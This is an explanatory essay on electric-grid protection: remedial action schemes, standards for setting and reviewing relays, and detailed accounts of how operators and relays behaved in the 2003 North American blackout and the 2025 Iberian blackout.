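A distance relay responds to conditions on or near one line, while a remedial action scheme can monitor several places and act somewhere else. In one of NERC's examples, two lines connect a power station to its customers, and neither can carry the station's full output alone. If one line trips, the scheme reduces the station's output before the other line overloads.

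The scheme is needed only when the station is producing a lot of power, so engineers set a condition for arming it. In another of NERC's examples, a scheme is armed when the combined flow on two lines exceeds 500 megawatts. Above that level, equipment at the substations checks whether each line is connected. When a line opens, a logic processor determines which generators to trip and sends the signals. The scheme does nothing if a line opens when the combined flow is below 500 megawatts.

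Some schemes arm themselves when the measured flow passes the threshold. An operator arms others, usually because a study or procedure calls for it. Manual arming lets the operator decide, but an operator may forget to arm the scheme and leave the grid without its protection, or leave it armed on a quiet day and risk tripping generators unnecessarily. NERC therefore wants control rooms to be able to see whether each scheme is in service and available. An automatically armed scheme can be in service but not armed, because the flow is still below its threshold.

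Designers must also ensure that one failed component does not stop the grid from meeting its performance requirements, except in schemes whose failure would have only limited effects. They can duplicate the equipment or arm more than the event requires. If the grid needs to lose 300 megawatts of generation, the scheme can arm four 100-megawatt units, so that tripping any three is enough. This improves dependability but reduces security, because a false operation now disconnects 400 megawatts. Engineers have to show that the grid could tolerate that loss.

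Before a new scheme enters service, its owner must submit the design, settings and supporting studies to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that supervises the grid across a wide area in real time. The coordinator normally has four months to review them. It checks, among other things, whether the scheme could interfere with other schemes or ordinary relays. The owner must resolve every problem the coordinator finds before switching the scheme on. NERC gave the coordinator this job because it has the widest view of the grid and is less likely to have a stake in the scheme.

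A planning coordinator evaluates each scheme at least every five years, and its owner tests it at least every six years, or every twelve if its possible effects are limited. When a scheme operates, or fails to operate when expected, the owner has 120 days to analyse what happened. If any of these checks reveals a deficiency, the owner has six months to produce a plan for correcting it. The version of the standard that introduced these duties took effect in January 2021, so the first six-year tests are due by 1 January 2027, according to Coyne. For schemes with limited effects, the first tests can wait until 2033.

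One gap in the approval process is that owners can change a threshold without fresh approval, though they need it to change what a scheme monitors, what it does or how its logic works. For example, they can lower the arming level from 500 to 450 megawatts or raise a load-shedding trigger from 1,000 to 1,100 amperes. The exemption is sensible because a four-month review of every adjustment would discourage owners from correcting outdated settings. But raising the trigger makes the scheme tolerate a heavier overload before it acts, and a badly chosen threshold can make a well-designed scheme fail. Until the next five-yearly evaluation, the main protection against such a mistake is the owner's own checking.

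The EU's guideline on transmission system operation, Regulation 2017/1485, calls these "special protection schemes". Transmission companies must make them selective and reliable, consider during design what would happen if they malfunctioned, and coordinate their functions and set-points with affected neighbours. The guideline does not require a separate organisation to approve each scheme, so its independent check is weaker than the North American one.

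### The life of a setting

Ordinary relays go through a less formal process. The table lists the main requirements at each stage. PRC-027-1 is the North American standard for coordinating relays, and PRC-005-6 covers their maintenance. The European entries come from Regulation 2017/1485.

| Stage | North America | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Owners review and update the short-circuit model (PRC-027-1) | Transmission companies choose set-points that clear faults quickly and selectively, with back-up |
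| Independent check | Owners review the calculated settings before using them (PRC-027-1) | Left to each company |
| Coordination | Owners of connected equipment exchange proposed settings and address problems (PRC-027-1) | Neighbouring companies agree set-points for the lines that join them |
| Commissioning | Owners tell neighbours about late changes (PRC-027-1) | Left to each company |
| Periodic review | Coordination study every six years, or a check for changed fault current (PRC-027-1); maintenance tests (PRC-005-6) | Companies review their protection strategy at least every five years |
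| Change control | Revised settings go through the same process as new ones (PRC-027-1) | Companies coordinate with neighbours before changing settings on shared lines |

To calculate the zone 2 setting for the relay at A, an engineer starts from a computer model of the currents that would flow during a fault, so the setting can only be as accurate as the model. A second person then reviews the setting, though NERC's *Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults* also allows an automated program to check it. Under the standard, each owner sets its own technical criteria, because owners have different equipment and philosophies of protection. The independent review therefore checks whether the setting follows the company's own rules, which may be poor.

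If another company owns line B–C, the two companies must exchange their proposed settings and reply to each other, even if only to confirm that they found no problem. Texas RE's *Protection System Standards* (2024), a presentation by the Texas reliability body, distinguishes this collaboration from coordination, which means that the relays operate in the intended order. Companies can complete the exchange and still have relays that trip in the wrong order. NERC allows owners to agree, on engineering judgement, to leave some problems unresolved.

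At commissioning, technicians feed voltages and currents into the relay to simulate faults at different distances. For the relay at A, a simulated fault at 60 kilometres should produce an immediate trip, and one at 110 kilometres should produce a trip after 0.4 seconds. These tests are good evidence that the relay will do what the engineer specified, but they do not check whether the specification was right. Maintenance has the same limitation. PRC-005-6 requires owners to verify that a relay's settings are as specified, at least every six years for relays without continuous monitoring and every twelve years for most monitored ones.

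A correct setting can also become wrong without anyone changing it. If the company that owns line B–C builds a new substation, D, 20 kilometres from B, the first section of the line will have an impedance of only 6 ohms. Zone 2 at A will still reach 7.5 ohms beyond B, so it will extend past D into the next section. Nobody will notice the problem until a fault occurs just beyond D and the breaker there sticks. The relays at A and B will then reach the end of their 0.4-second delays at the same time, and both lines may trip when only one needs to.

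Periodic review ought to find this mistake, but one of the permitted methods might miss it. Instead of repeating the full coordination study every six years, owners may compare the present fault current with an earlier baseline and repeat the study only if the current has changed by 15% or more. A new substation that divides a line in two barely changes the fault current at A or B, so the comparison would not trigger a study. The exchange of settings when D was built would be a better chance to catch the mistake, provided someone at the first company checked the new arrangement against the old relay at A.

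FERC noticed another weakness in the comparison before it approved the standard. Comparing conditions with a baseline shows whether they have changed, but not whether the settings were right to begin with. FERC's *Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults* (2018) recounts that FERC first proposed to require an initial study from owners who chose this method. NERC and the utilities objected to the cost. NERC also argued that the overwhelming majority of owners had very likely done such studies already, and that poor coordination was not a widespread risk. FERC dropped the proposal. NERC may have been right about most owners, but without the requirement there is no systematic way to find those who had not done a study.

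The six-year interval was a compromise, and FERC kept it despite objections from both sides. El Paso Electric told FERC that it was too short and would take resources from more useful work. Two regional reliability bodies had earlier argued that it was too long, and one of them recommended 24 months.

Hurried changes are another weak point. If a relay fails at night, the replacement may be a different model whose settings don't correspond exactly to the old ones. PRC-027-1 requires owners to tell their neighbours about revisions that arise from emergency replacements, commissioning or investigations of misoperations, but the notice can come after the new setting is in use. Owners also need a reliable record of which settings are in which relay, so that the next engineer doesn't base a calculation on an outdated file.

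These rules change slowly. A draft revision of PRC-005 received only 35% industry approval, and *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Ndusorouwa, 2026) reported no progress on it in July 2026. According to NAESB's *WEQ SRS Work Paper*, NERC expects to move its revisions of PRC-005 and PRC-006 into a new standards process that will not be fully running until late 2027.

The engineer's part in this work may be changing. Ndusorouwa also describes research by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, on an AI tool that reads substation diagrams and develops relay settings. A NERC working group is preparing a short paper on such uses. The settings would still be numbers that an engineer could read, recalculate and test before they went into a relay. But a company might use the same tool to set every relay on a line and then to check the settings, which would bring back the risk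 of a shared error that voting cannot correct.

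## What did people and relays each do in the 2003 blackout?

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from northern Ohio across parts of eight American states and Ontario. It cut off 61,800 megawatts of load in an area home to about 50 million people, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. The final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force describes a slow failure followed by a very fast one. Until 16:05:57, operators had time to act but did not understand how bad conditions had become. Over the next seven minutes, relays and other automatic controls made almost all the important decisions.

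### An hour without alarms

At 13:31, Eastlake 5, a 597-megawatt generating unit on the shore of Lake Erie, disconnected while supporting the local voltage. FirstEnergy, the utility serving Cleveland and Akron, imported more power to replace it, but nobody there studied what might happen if something else failed. Later simulations showed that with Eastlake 5 running, the grid could have lost the first major line that failed that afternoon and still have withstood another loss without an emergency overload.

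At 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled. New data piled up behind the event it was processing, and operators stopped receiving alarms without realising it. The server running the software failed at 14:41, and the system automatically moved its programs, including the stalled one, to a backup server. The backup was not really independent, because it took over the stalled program, and it failed 13 minutes later.

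With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Automatic messages alerted the computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the control room, and the alarms were still not working.

FirstEnergy's computers were still collecting accurate measurements and sending them to neighbouring organisations. If the operators had known that their alarms had failed, they could have searched the screens by hand, although this would have been slow. But the system had no way to warn them of the failure, so they took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

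MISO, which was responsible for overseeing FirstEnergy's part of the grid, had a separate problem. Around midday, one of its analysts turned off the automatic five-minute updates of its grid model to correct an error, then forgot to turn them back on before going to lunch. Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but the model still did not work because it showed a line in southern Ohio as in service when it had tripped at 14:02. MISO's tools were not fully working again until 16:04.

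Meanwhile, FirstEnergy lost three 345-kilovolt lines, all because trees had grown too close to them.

| Time | Line | Load when it tripped |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% of emergency rating |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton | 93% |

The relays correctly disconnected these lines, because each had a real short circuit. The second line failed 26 minutes after the first, within the 30 minutes that the rules gave operators to prepare for another loss. Even if operators had noticed the first failure, they could have followed the rules and still not been ready for the second.

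People elsewhere noticed that something was wrong. The neighbouring utility AEP phoned at 14:32 about a brief trip on the Star–South Canton line, and again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator had received no alarm and saw no problem. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant called three times about electrical disturbances, and warned in the last call, at 15:46, that the plant was close to disconnecting. At 15:42, a FirstEnergy operator told the computer staff that they had "something seriously sick". Operators rarely shared these clues and kept separate handwritten logs. The person responsible for voltage worked across the hall from those responsible for the lines. FirstEnergy never formally declared an emergency.

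After the third line failed, more power moved onto the smaller 138-kilovolt lines around Akron. Many of these sagged into objects below them. Their failures cut off customers using about 600 megawatts and pushed more power onto Sammis–Star, the last 345-kilovolt route into the area from the south-east.

### Could operators have prevented it?

At 15:35, AEP asked PJM, the coordinator for its part of the grid, to relieve the overload on Star–South Canton by cutting 350 megawatts of power trades. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to work. Investigators found that these cuts would have made little difference anyway, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers. The effective remedy was to disconnect some of those customers.

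Investigators simulated the effect of shedding load in the Cleveland–Akron area before 15:41. Shedding 500 megawatts would have reduced the load on the Star–South Canton line from 91% to 87% of its emergency rating, and shedding another 500 would have reduced it to 81%. The line might have tripped anyway because it was already touching a tree, but the simulations indicated that the load shedding would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service.

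Just before 16:05:57, disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of load, about 12% of FirstEnergy's total, would have reduced the load on the Sammis–Star line from 120% of its rating to 101% and raised the voltage at one end from 90.8% of normal to 95.9%. The task force concluded that this could have averted the blackout, which eventually cut off roughly 40 times as much load.

FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to order load shedding, and the simulations are good evidence that it would have saved the grid, but it is much less clear that the operators could have done it in time. They could open few of the necessary breakers remotely, and the company's emergency plan relied on sending staff out to switch circuits. Only 24 minutes passed between the loss of the third line and the loss of Sammis–Star. In 2025, Entergy needed 33 minutes to relieve its overload in Louisiana, although it had a direct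 order to shed load and had to shed only a third as much. FirstEnergy's operators would have had to recognise the emergency themselves, and they had not been trained to do so on a simulator.

The organisations also used different emergency limits for the Sammis–Star line. FirstEnergy's limit was 1,310 megavolt-amperes, a unit that counts both useful and reactive power, while MISO, PJM and AEP used 1,076. PJM would therefore have treated a flow of 1,200 as an emergency when FirstEnergy would not. When PJM phoned at 15:56 to warn that the line was over its emergency limit, FirstEnergy could not confirm it.

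### Seven minutes of automatic action

The Sammis–Star transmission line tripped at 16:05:57, although there was no short circuit on it. For the next three minutes the grid stabilized after each further loss, and then it began to break up.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star trips |
| 16:08:59 to 16:09:06 | Two more 345-kilovolt routes across Ohio trip |
| 16:10:36 to 16:10:38 | Lines across Michigan trip, cutting Detroit off from the west |
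| 16:10:38.6 | The last 345-kilovolt line from Cleveland to Pennsylvania trips |
| 16:10:45 | The north-east separates from the rest of the eastern grid |
| 16:10:46 to 16:12 | The north-east splits into smaller areas, and most of them black out |

When the line to Pennsylvania tripped, Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit could draw outside power only through Ontario. Power surged around Lake Erie to reach them, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped to 3,700 megawatts. Just over a second later, 2,100 megawatts was flowing from Michigan into Ontario. The whole north-east separated from the rest of the eastern grid about six seconds after the surge began. An operator might have received one or two new sets of measurements in those six seconds.

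By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down. Only 29 tripped between the loss of Sammis–Star and the start of the surge. Another 50 tripped as parts of the grid fell out of step, and 431 after the north-east had separated. The break-up therefore caused most of the generator losses, though these losses made it much harder for the separated areas to survive.

### Why healthy lines tripped

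The Sammis–Star relay responded to heavy load as if it were a distant fault. A severe overload on a weakened grid raises current and lowers voltage, as a short circuit does, so the impedance the relay calculates drops in both cases. Zone 3 is the most likely to treat an overload as a fault because it reaches furthest.

Suppose a 345-kilovolt line has a rating of 1,000 amperes. The voltage between one wire and the ground is normally 345 ÷ √3, or 199 kilovolts. If the voltage falls to 85% of normal and the current rises to 150% of the rating, the relay measures:

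(0.85 × 199,200 volts) ÷ 1,500 amperes = 113 ohms

Whether the relay trips also depends on the angle between the voltage and current waves. With ordinary load, the current might lag the voltage by 30 degrees, or one-twelfth of a cycle. With a fault on the line, it might lag by about 80 degrees. Many distance relays have a circular tripping zone, which engineers call a mho characteristic. It reaches furthest at the angle expected for a fault and less far at other angles:

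reach at the load angle = full reach × cos(fault angle − load angle)

A relay that reaches 200 ohms at 80 degrees reaches 200 × cos 50°, or 129 ohms, at 30 degrees. The measured 113 ohms is inside the zone, so the relay trips a line that has no fault. A relay that reaches 130 ohms at 80 degrees reaches 84 ohms at 30 degrees, so it leaves the line in service.

| Load, at a 30-degree angle | Measured impedance | Relay reaching 200 ohms | Relay reaching 130 ohms |
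|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of rating, normal voltage | 199 ohms | Stays closed | Stays closed |
| 150% of rating, normal voltage | 133 ohms | Stays closed | Stays closed |
| 150% of rating, 85% voltage | 113 ohms | Trips | Stays closed |

The longer-reaching relay would cause no trouble on an ordinary day and would tolerate even a 50% overload at normal voltage, so an engineer could use it for years without seeing the danger.

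Reactive power makes a false trip more likely because it increases the angle between voltage and current. At 45 degrees, the 200-ohm relay reaches 164 ohms and would trip at about 122% of the line's rating, even at normal voltage. On the Sammis–Star line, the reactive flow was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day, and the voltage was also low.

Within five minutes of Sammis–Star tripping, 13 more important lines tripped in the same way. Some had zone 2 relays that engineers had set to reach as far as a zone 3 relay. Several of these relays, in Michigan, overreached their lines by more than 200% and had no deliberate delay. Consumers Power, which maintained those lines, later cut the reach from 88 ohms to 55, so a line can now carry 60% more current at the same voltage and angle before the relay trips.

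### Did automation spread the blackout?

There is strong evidence that relays made the blackout worse. The task force concluded that the zone 2 and 3 relays "greatly expanded and accelerated" its spread, though they did not cause it. Investigators estimated that without these trips, an overloaded line might have stayed in service for another 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into an object below. One 138-kilovolt line near Canton had lasted 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal rating. Without the trips, the grid might have deteriorated over 15 minutes to an hour, which could have given people time to shed load.

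It is less certain that operators would have used the time well. They had already missed many warnings, but by 16:05 FirstEnergy's staff knew they were in trouble and MISO's model was working again. Automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage would have been more reliable, because it works within seconds and does not depend on anyone recognising an emergency, but northern Ohio had none. The investigators' simulations suggest that such a scheme might have operated by 16:09:06 and removed enough load to reduce or eliminate the later overloads. Elsewhere, the task force writes that neither operators nor automatic intervention could have limited the cascade after 16:05:57. That is consistent with the simulations only if it refers to the equipment in place that day.

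However, the line relays operated as set, and automatic protection also helped. It disconnected generators and lines before extreme conditions could damage them, which left equipment available for restoring power. Relays on two long lines between Pennsylvania and New York tripped early in the surge and helped keep the blackout out of most of Pennsylvania. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces kept their power, partly because of automatic load shedding. An area centred on western New York, with about 5,700 megawatts of demand, also kept its power and became the base for restoring service in New York and Ontario. Investigators considered whether a special scheme could have deliberately separated the regions before the surge reached them, but found no signal that could have triggered it in time.

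But a relay can follow its settings and still trip when it shouldn't. Some generators had relays set to disconnect them when voltage fell to a threshold of 90% of normal or higher, although investigators saw no reason for a threshold above 80%. Others disconnected before load shedding could restore the balance, because nobody had coordinated the generators' settings with those for load shedding. In Canada, a remedial action scheme built to respond to the loss of one particular line tripped 380 megawatts of generation while that line was still in service, because the surge had produced conditions that the scheme could not distinguish from the loss of the line.

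The evidence supports blaming the choice of relay settings more than the use of automatic protection. People had to delegate the response to short circuits and surges, but they did not have to let relays trip overloaded lines within seconds when the wires could have carried the extra current for many minutes. The danger was known before the blackout, and many regions of the United States and Canada had already stopped using zone 3 relays on lines of 230 kilovolts and above because these relays could trip on load. Other companies kept them, and no binding rule required a change.

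### The loadability rule

In February 2004, NERC told transmission owners to review their zone 3 relay settings on lines of 230 kilovolts and above. The task force wanted the review to also cover important 115- and 138-kilovolt lines, and zone 2 relays that behaved like zone 3 relays. A separate standard addressed "loadability", the amount of load a line can carry before its relays trip. FERC approved the first version on 18 March 2010, more than six years after the blackout, according to its *Relay Performance During Stable Power Swings Reliability Standard*.

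That version, NERC's *PRC-023-1*, gives owners 13 criteria and requires them to meet one at each end of a line. Under the first criterion, a relay must not trip at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating for a period of about four hours. Engineers must check this at 85% of normal voltage and a 30-degree load angle, the same conditions as in the worked example, so the 200-ohm relay would fail and the 130-ohm relay would pass. The longest reach allowed would be just under 113 ÷ cos 50°, or about 176 ohms.

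NERC petitioned for the current version, PRC-023-6, in March 2023, and FERC (2024) ruled on it the following January. The basic test is the same. Before the rule, a company could decide how to balance back-up protection against the risk of tripping on load, but the load test now limits that choice. An engineer who wants a 200-ohm reach to cover faults on a distant line has to find another form of back-up or qualify under a different criterion. Shortening the reach is not always enough, because the standard also requires reliable protection for all faults.

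A relay can pass the test and still trip on load if conditions are worse than the test assumes. When the East Lima–Fostoria Central line tripped at 16:09:06 on the day of the blackout, the voltage was down to 80%. At that voltage and 150% of rated current, the line in the example would present 106 ohms, so a relay set close to the limit would trip. The test was also not designed for surges like the one around Lake Erie, which set off zone 1 relays that had no delay. When FERC approved the first loadability standard, it directed NERC to develop a separate standard for relays during stable power swings, in which generators move back and forth against one another but stay in step.

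## How do operating limits buy time, and what happened in Spain when the margin was gone?

A relay responds to the conditions it measures, so operators can make cascades less likely by controlling those conditions. They keep flows, voltages and reserves within an operating envelope, a range in which studies show the grid would survive the failures on a prepared list. A good envelope also gives people time, because conditions have to worsen further before automatic devices take over. According to official calculations, Spain's grid was inside its envelope all morning on 28 April 2025, but it collapsed at 12:33, less than 90 seconds after voltages began their final rise.

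### The operating envelope

The basic requirement, called the N-1 criterion, is that a grid with N important elements must keep working after it loses any one of them. No other line may overload, voltages must stay within limits and generators must stay synchronized. Engineers simulate a list of such losses, called contingencies, to find the flows and voltages from which the grid would recover.

Suppose two identical lines supply a city. Each can carry 1,000 megawatts indefinitely, or 1,200 megawatts for 15 minutes before it overheats. Together they could carry 2,000 megawatts, but if one tripped, the other would have to carry everything. Operators can safely run the pair at a combined 1,200 megawatts if they can always bring the flow down to 1,000 within 15 minutes, but if they need 25 minutes, they should stay at 1,000. Whether the extra 200 megawatts are safe therefore depends on how quickly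 operators can decide and act.

Limits change whenever a line goes out of service or generation changes, so control rooms recheck them with contingency-analysis software. American operators typically run it every five minutes. The EU's guideline on transmission system operation requires operators to check at least every 15 minutes.

North American rules give operators at most 30 minutes to get back within any limit whose violation could start a cascade. The EU guideline sets no common time limit, but requires the grid company to restore a normal state as soon as possible after a loss, so that the grid could survive the next one. In practice, the deadline depends on how long the equipment can tolerate the strain. Under either rule, the grid is exposed until the correction takes effect.

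Voltage limits give operators time in a similar way. Equipment on a 400-kilovolt grid can run somewhat above 400 kilovolts, but at some level generators may disconnect to avoid damage. The time available is the gap between that level and the highest voltage operators accept, divided by how fast the voltage is rising. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), sponsored by the Spanish utilities Iberdrola and Endesa, reports two such rises. On 22 April 2025, voltage in south-west Spain rose by about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes. Six days later, it rose in places by more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds.

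| Highest voltage operators accept | Generators may disconnect at | Time at 20 kV in two minutes | Time at 15 kV in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 kV | 440 kV | 2 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 435 kV | 440 kV | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 435 kV | 435 kV | None | None |

Most European grids use a 420-kilovolt limit. Spain's was 435 kilovolts, and its generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Even 40 seconds is too short for a plan that relies on a person, but two minutes might be enough for a well-practised action.

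### Warnings before noon

The blackout in Spain and Portugal was Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation by 49 experts from grid companies and regulators. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a digest of the panel's 472-page report, states that more than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain.

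The day was mild and sunny, solar output was high in the south-west, and Spain was exporting about 5,000 megawatts. Solar and wind farms there absorbed some reactive power, which helped to hold voltage down. But Spanish rules had them operate at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars (the unit of reactive power) for each megawatt it produces. If such plants cut their output by 500 megawatts, they absorb about 100 megavars less, and voltage rises.

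Most other countries with a lot of wind and solar power abandoned this arrangement ten to twenty years ago, according to EPRI. Spain could still have operated safely if enough equipment elsewhere had been able to adjust reactive power quickly. In the centre and south, that equipment was large conventional generators, and EPRI found that fewer of the designated units were running that day than on any other recorded in 2025. One unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before, and another replaced it overnight, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). In the morning, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, ran security assessments and concluded that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day.

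Voltage had already been fluctuating widely. On 22 April it rose above 440 kilovolts at some points in the south-west, and protection systems disconnected customers on the high-voltage grid. Two days later it fell by about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes. On 28 April it approached 435 kilovolts in part of the grid shortly after 10:30.

Between 11:04 and 11:09, voltage rose by about 30 kilovolts at some substations, and transformers supplying the railways tripped at two of them. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) says the main grid's voltage was within limits at the time and suggests that the railway company had adjusted its transformers too slowly. Red Eléctrica calls the episode a possible prelude to the blackout, yet concludes that nothing significant happened before noon. Those two judgements are hard to reconcile.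 Equipment disconnected during a fast voltage rise while the main grid was within its limits, and the cascade started the same way 90 minutes later.

### Two oscillations and their cure

At 12:03, power and voltage began to swing across Spain and Portugal at 0.63 hertz, or about once every 1.6 seconds, and they continued to do so until 12:08. The panel traced the oscillation to the power electronics of generators in southern Spain. Red Eléctrica points to one solar plant in the province of Badajoz, then producing about 250 megawatts, and suspects a fault in its controls. EPRI analyzed measurements from 74 points and also placed the source in that region, but was less sure that a single plant was driving the swings.

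A second, slower oscillation ran from 12:19 to 12:22. It had a frequency of about 0.2 hertz, or one swing every five seconds, and followed a familiar pattern in which distant parts of the European grid swing against one another. In the worst places, each oscillation moved the voltage by nearly 30 kilovolts and took it as low as 375 kilovolts.

Operators in Spain and France followed a protocol they had agreed in advance. Its measures stopped the swings, but most of them also raised voltage.

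| Measure | Why operators took it | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect 400-kilovolt lines in Spain | To tie generators together more tightly | Lightly loaded lines produced more reactive power |
| Cut exports to France by 1,300 megawatts and to Portugal by 545 | To relieve the long route along which power was swinging | Emptier lines consumed less reactive power, and solar plants that cut output absorbed less |
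| Fix the direct-current link to France at 1,000 megawatts | To stop its flow from following the swings | Spain went on exporting through it during the collapse |
| Disconnect shunt reactors | To correct low voltage during the swings | Less equipment was left to hold voltage down |

A shunt reactor, a large coil, absorbs a roughly fixed amount of reactive power whenever it is in service, whereas a suitable generator can keep adjusting how much it absorbs. Voltage was low, so operators reasonably disconnected reactors, but they needed them again a few minutes later.

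By 12:22 voltage was climbing across the country, and operators began to reconnect reactors and called for more conventional generation in the south. The gas plant they chose needed an hour and a half to start, but the blackout was 11 minutes away. EPRI asks why operators did not use hydroelectric plants, many of which start quickly and can control voltage. Spain has about 20,000 megawatts of hydroelectric capacity, and several large units had shut down that morning because of market prices. The Spanish and European reports that EPRI reviewed discuss only gas plants, so the question is fair, though some hydro units may have been unsuitable.

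### From 12:32 to the collapse

At 12:32:00 the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid was below 420 kilovolts and the oscillations had died away. Over the next 57 seconds, large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, and their absorption of reactive power fell with it. Smaller wind and solar plants lost another 208 megawatts. Demand on the local networks also appeared to rise by about 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop solar panels were tripping on high voltage. Then larger plants began to disconnect.

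| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz trip, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco trips on low frequency |
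| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the grid collapses |

The three main trips removed 2,010 megawatts in about 21 seconds. Each one raised the voltage because the lost plants stopped absorbing reactive power (165 megavars in Granada, by Red Eléctrica's figures) and because power flows towards the north shrank, which left the lines more lightly loaded. The higher voltage then tripped more plants.

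The Granada trip is the most revealing because voltage on the main grid there was only 417.9 kilovolts, according to Modern Power Systems. That is below even the stricter European limit. The relay that acted was on the other side of the transformer, where several wind and solar plants share a 220-kilovolt network. Such transformers have tap changers, which adjust the ratio between the two voltages in small steps. Tap changers typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before the first step, according to EPRI, so they can lag behind a fast rise in voltage.

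Suppose a transformer is set to supply 230 kilovolts to a smaller network when the 400-kilovolt main grid has fallen to 380. If the main grid rises to 418 before the tap changer moves, the smaller network also rises 10%, to 253 kilovolts. That is the highest voltage that Spanish rules require a generator on a 220-kilovolt grid to withstand for an hour. Red Eléctrica infers that something like this happened at Granada. If so, an operator watching the 400-kilovolt readings would have seen an acceptable voltage until the trip.

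Nineteen seconds later, the grid at Badajoz was much closer to its limit. The last control-room reading at the point where the first plants connected was 434.0 kilovolts, and the substation's main conductors were at about 430. A faster instrument recorded 435.4 at the moment of the trip, but Modern Power Systems notes that the loss of generation may already have affected that value.

### The limits, the reactors and the relays

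The panel found no single cause, but three of its findings concern decisions that people had made long before 28 April. One was the 435-kilovolt limit, which Digital Substation traces to a Spanish grid code of 1998. The harmonised European range is 380 to 420 kilovolts. Sources also differ on what the Spanish limit allowed. EPRI understood the Spanish regulator to permit continuous operation at 435 kilovolts, while Power Magazine describes it as a limit for brief conditions. According to a footnote in ENTSO-E's slides, such values may occur occasionally.

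The high limit probably had its effect before the first trip, which it did not directly cause. At 12:32:00, a 420-kilovolt limit would not have required operators to do anything. But with a lower limit, the voltages of that morning and the previous week would have counted as violations. Red Eléctrica would have had to find more ways of holding voltage down, and some of the equipment for doing so might have been in service at noon. A lower limit would also have left more room between normal operating voltages and the level at which older plants could disconnect.

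A second weakness was that Red Eléctrica switched the reactors by hand. At 12:32 it had about 58% of their capacity in service, and the reactors already reconnected had helped to steady the voltage until then. The rest could have absorbed more reactive power, but a person had to decide on and carry out each connection, and in the last minute voltage rose too fast for that. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

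According to EPRI, Spain's public rules did not require operators to keep reactive reserves. They also set no limit on how fast voltage could change and no separate limits for voltage after a contingency. The limits covered the voltage at a given moment, but not how much equipment was left to correct it. The rules therefore treated a grid at 418 kilovolts with every reactor in service the same as one at 418 kilovolts with half its reactors in reserve, although the first is in a much worse position.

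The third weakness was in the relays. At least ten of the trips broke the applicable requirements, according to Digital Substation. Some plants had overvoltage thresholds lower than the rules allowed. Others tripped without a delay to let a brief spike pass, or measured the voltage somewhere other than the point where the plant joined the grid. The Spanish relays measured a real overvoltage, unlike the American relays that misread heavy load as a distant fault in 2003, but many disconnected their plants when the grid still needed them.

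Conventional generators also contributed. Spanish rules required them to adjust their reactive power towards a reference value but counted a generator as compliant if it did so for 75% of the samples in each hour. Some generators did not meet even that standard. The rules set no response time, and generators paid no penalty for falling short. Spain had few other fast devices to make up the difference. EPRI lists one STATCOM, which uses power electronics to adjust reactive power almost instantly, and two direct-current converters, all in the north or connected at lower voltage.

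### Why load shedding could not help

Automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal worked as designed. Relays disconnected about 2,000 megawatts of pumps at hydroelectric plants when the grid's frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, and another 588 megawatts at 49.3 hertz. At 49 hertz they began to disconnect industrial and other customers.

Load shedding disconnects customers to correct a shortage of generation. By then the grid did have a shortage, but it also had too much reactive power, which disconnecting customers made worse. With even less power flowing through the lines, voltage rose further and tripped more generators, which increased the shortage. Red Eléctrica believes this spread the voltage problem to the northern half of the country.

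Load shedding also started too late, because it is triggered by a fall in frequency, and the frequency fell visibly only after the three main trips. A scheme that responded to voltage might have acted sooner, but it would have had to do something other than cut load. Cutting load might have saved northern Ohio in 2003, where the voltage was low, by raising it and relieving the lines. In Spain the voltage was already high, so cutting load would have raised it further. EPRI points out that tripping generators would also have made it worse, which leaves few emergency actions: connecting reactors, ordering plants to absorb more reactive power or making large batteries charge. Cutting off the affected area is possible in theory, but EPRI considers it very risky.

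More inertia would not have saved the grid either. In the panel's simulations with added inertia, Spain and Portugal still fell out of step because the voltage cascade kept disconnecting generation.

The fixed setting on the direct-current link did further harm. Operators had chosen it to damp the oscillations, which it did. But as Spain ran short of power, the link kept sending 1,000 megawatts to France until the final second, and nobody had time to change the setting.

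### More than a hundred switching actions

EPRI's review concentrates on the control room. It counts more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning, mostly on reactors and lines. Operators switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours, and took others out of service and put them back less than ten minutes later. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage target of a direct-current link.

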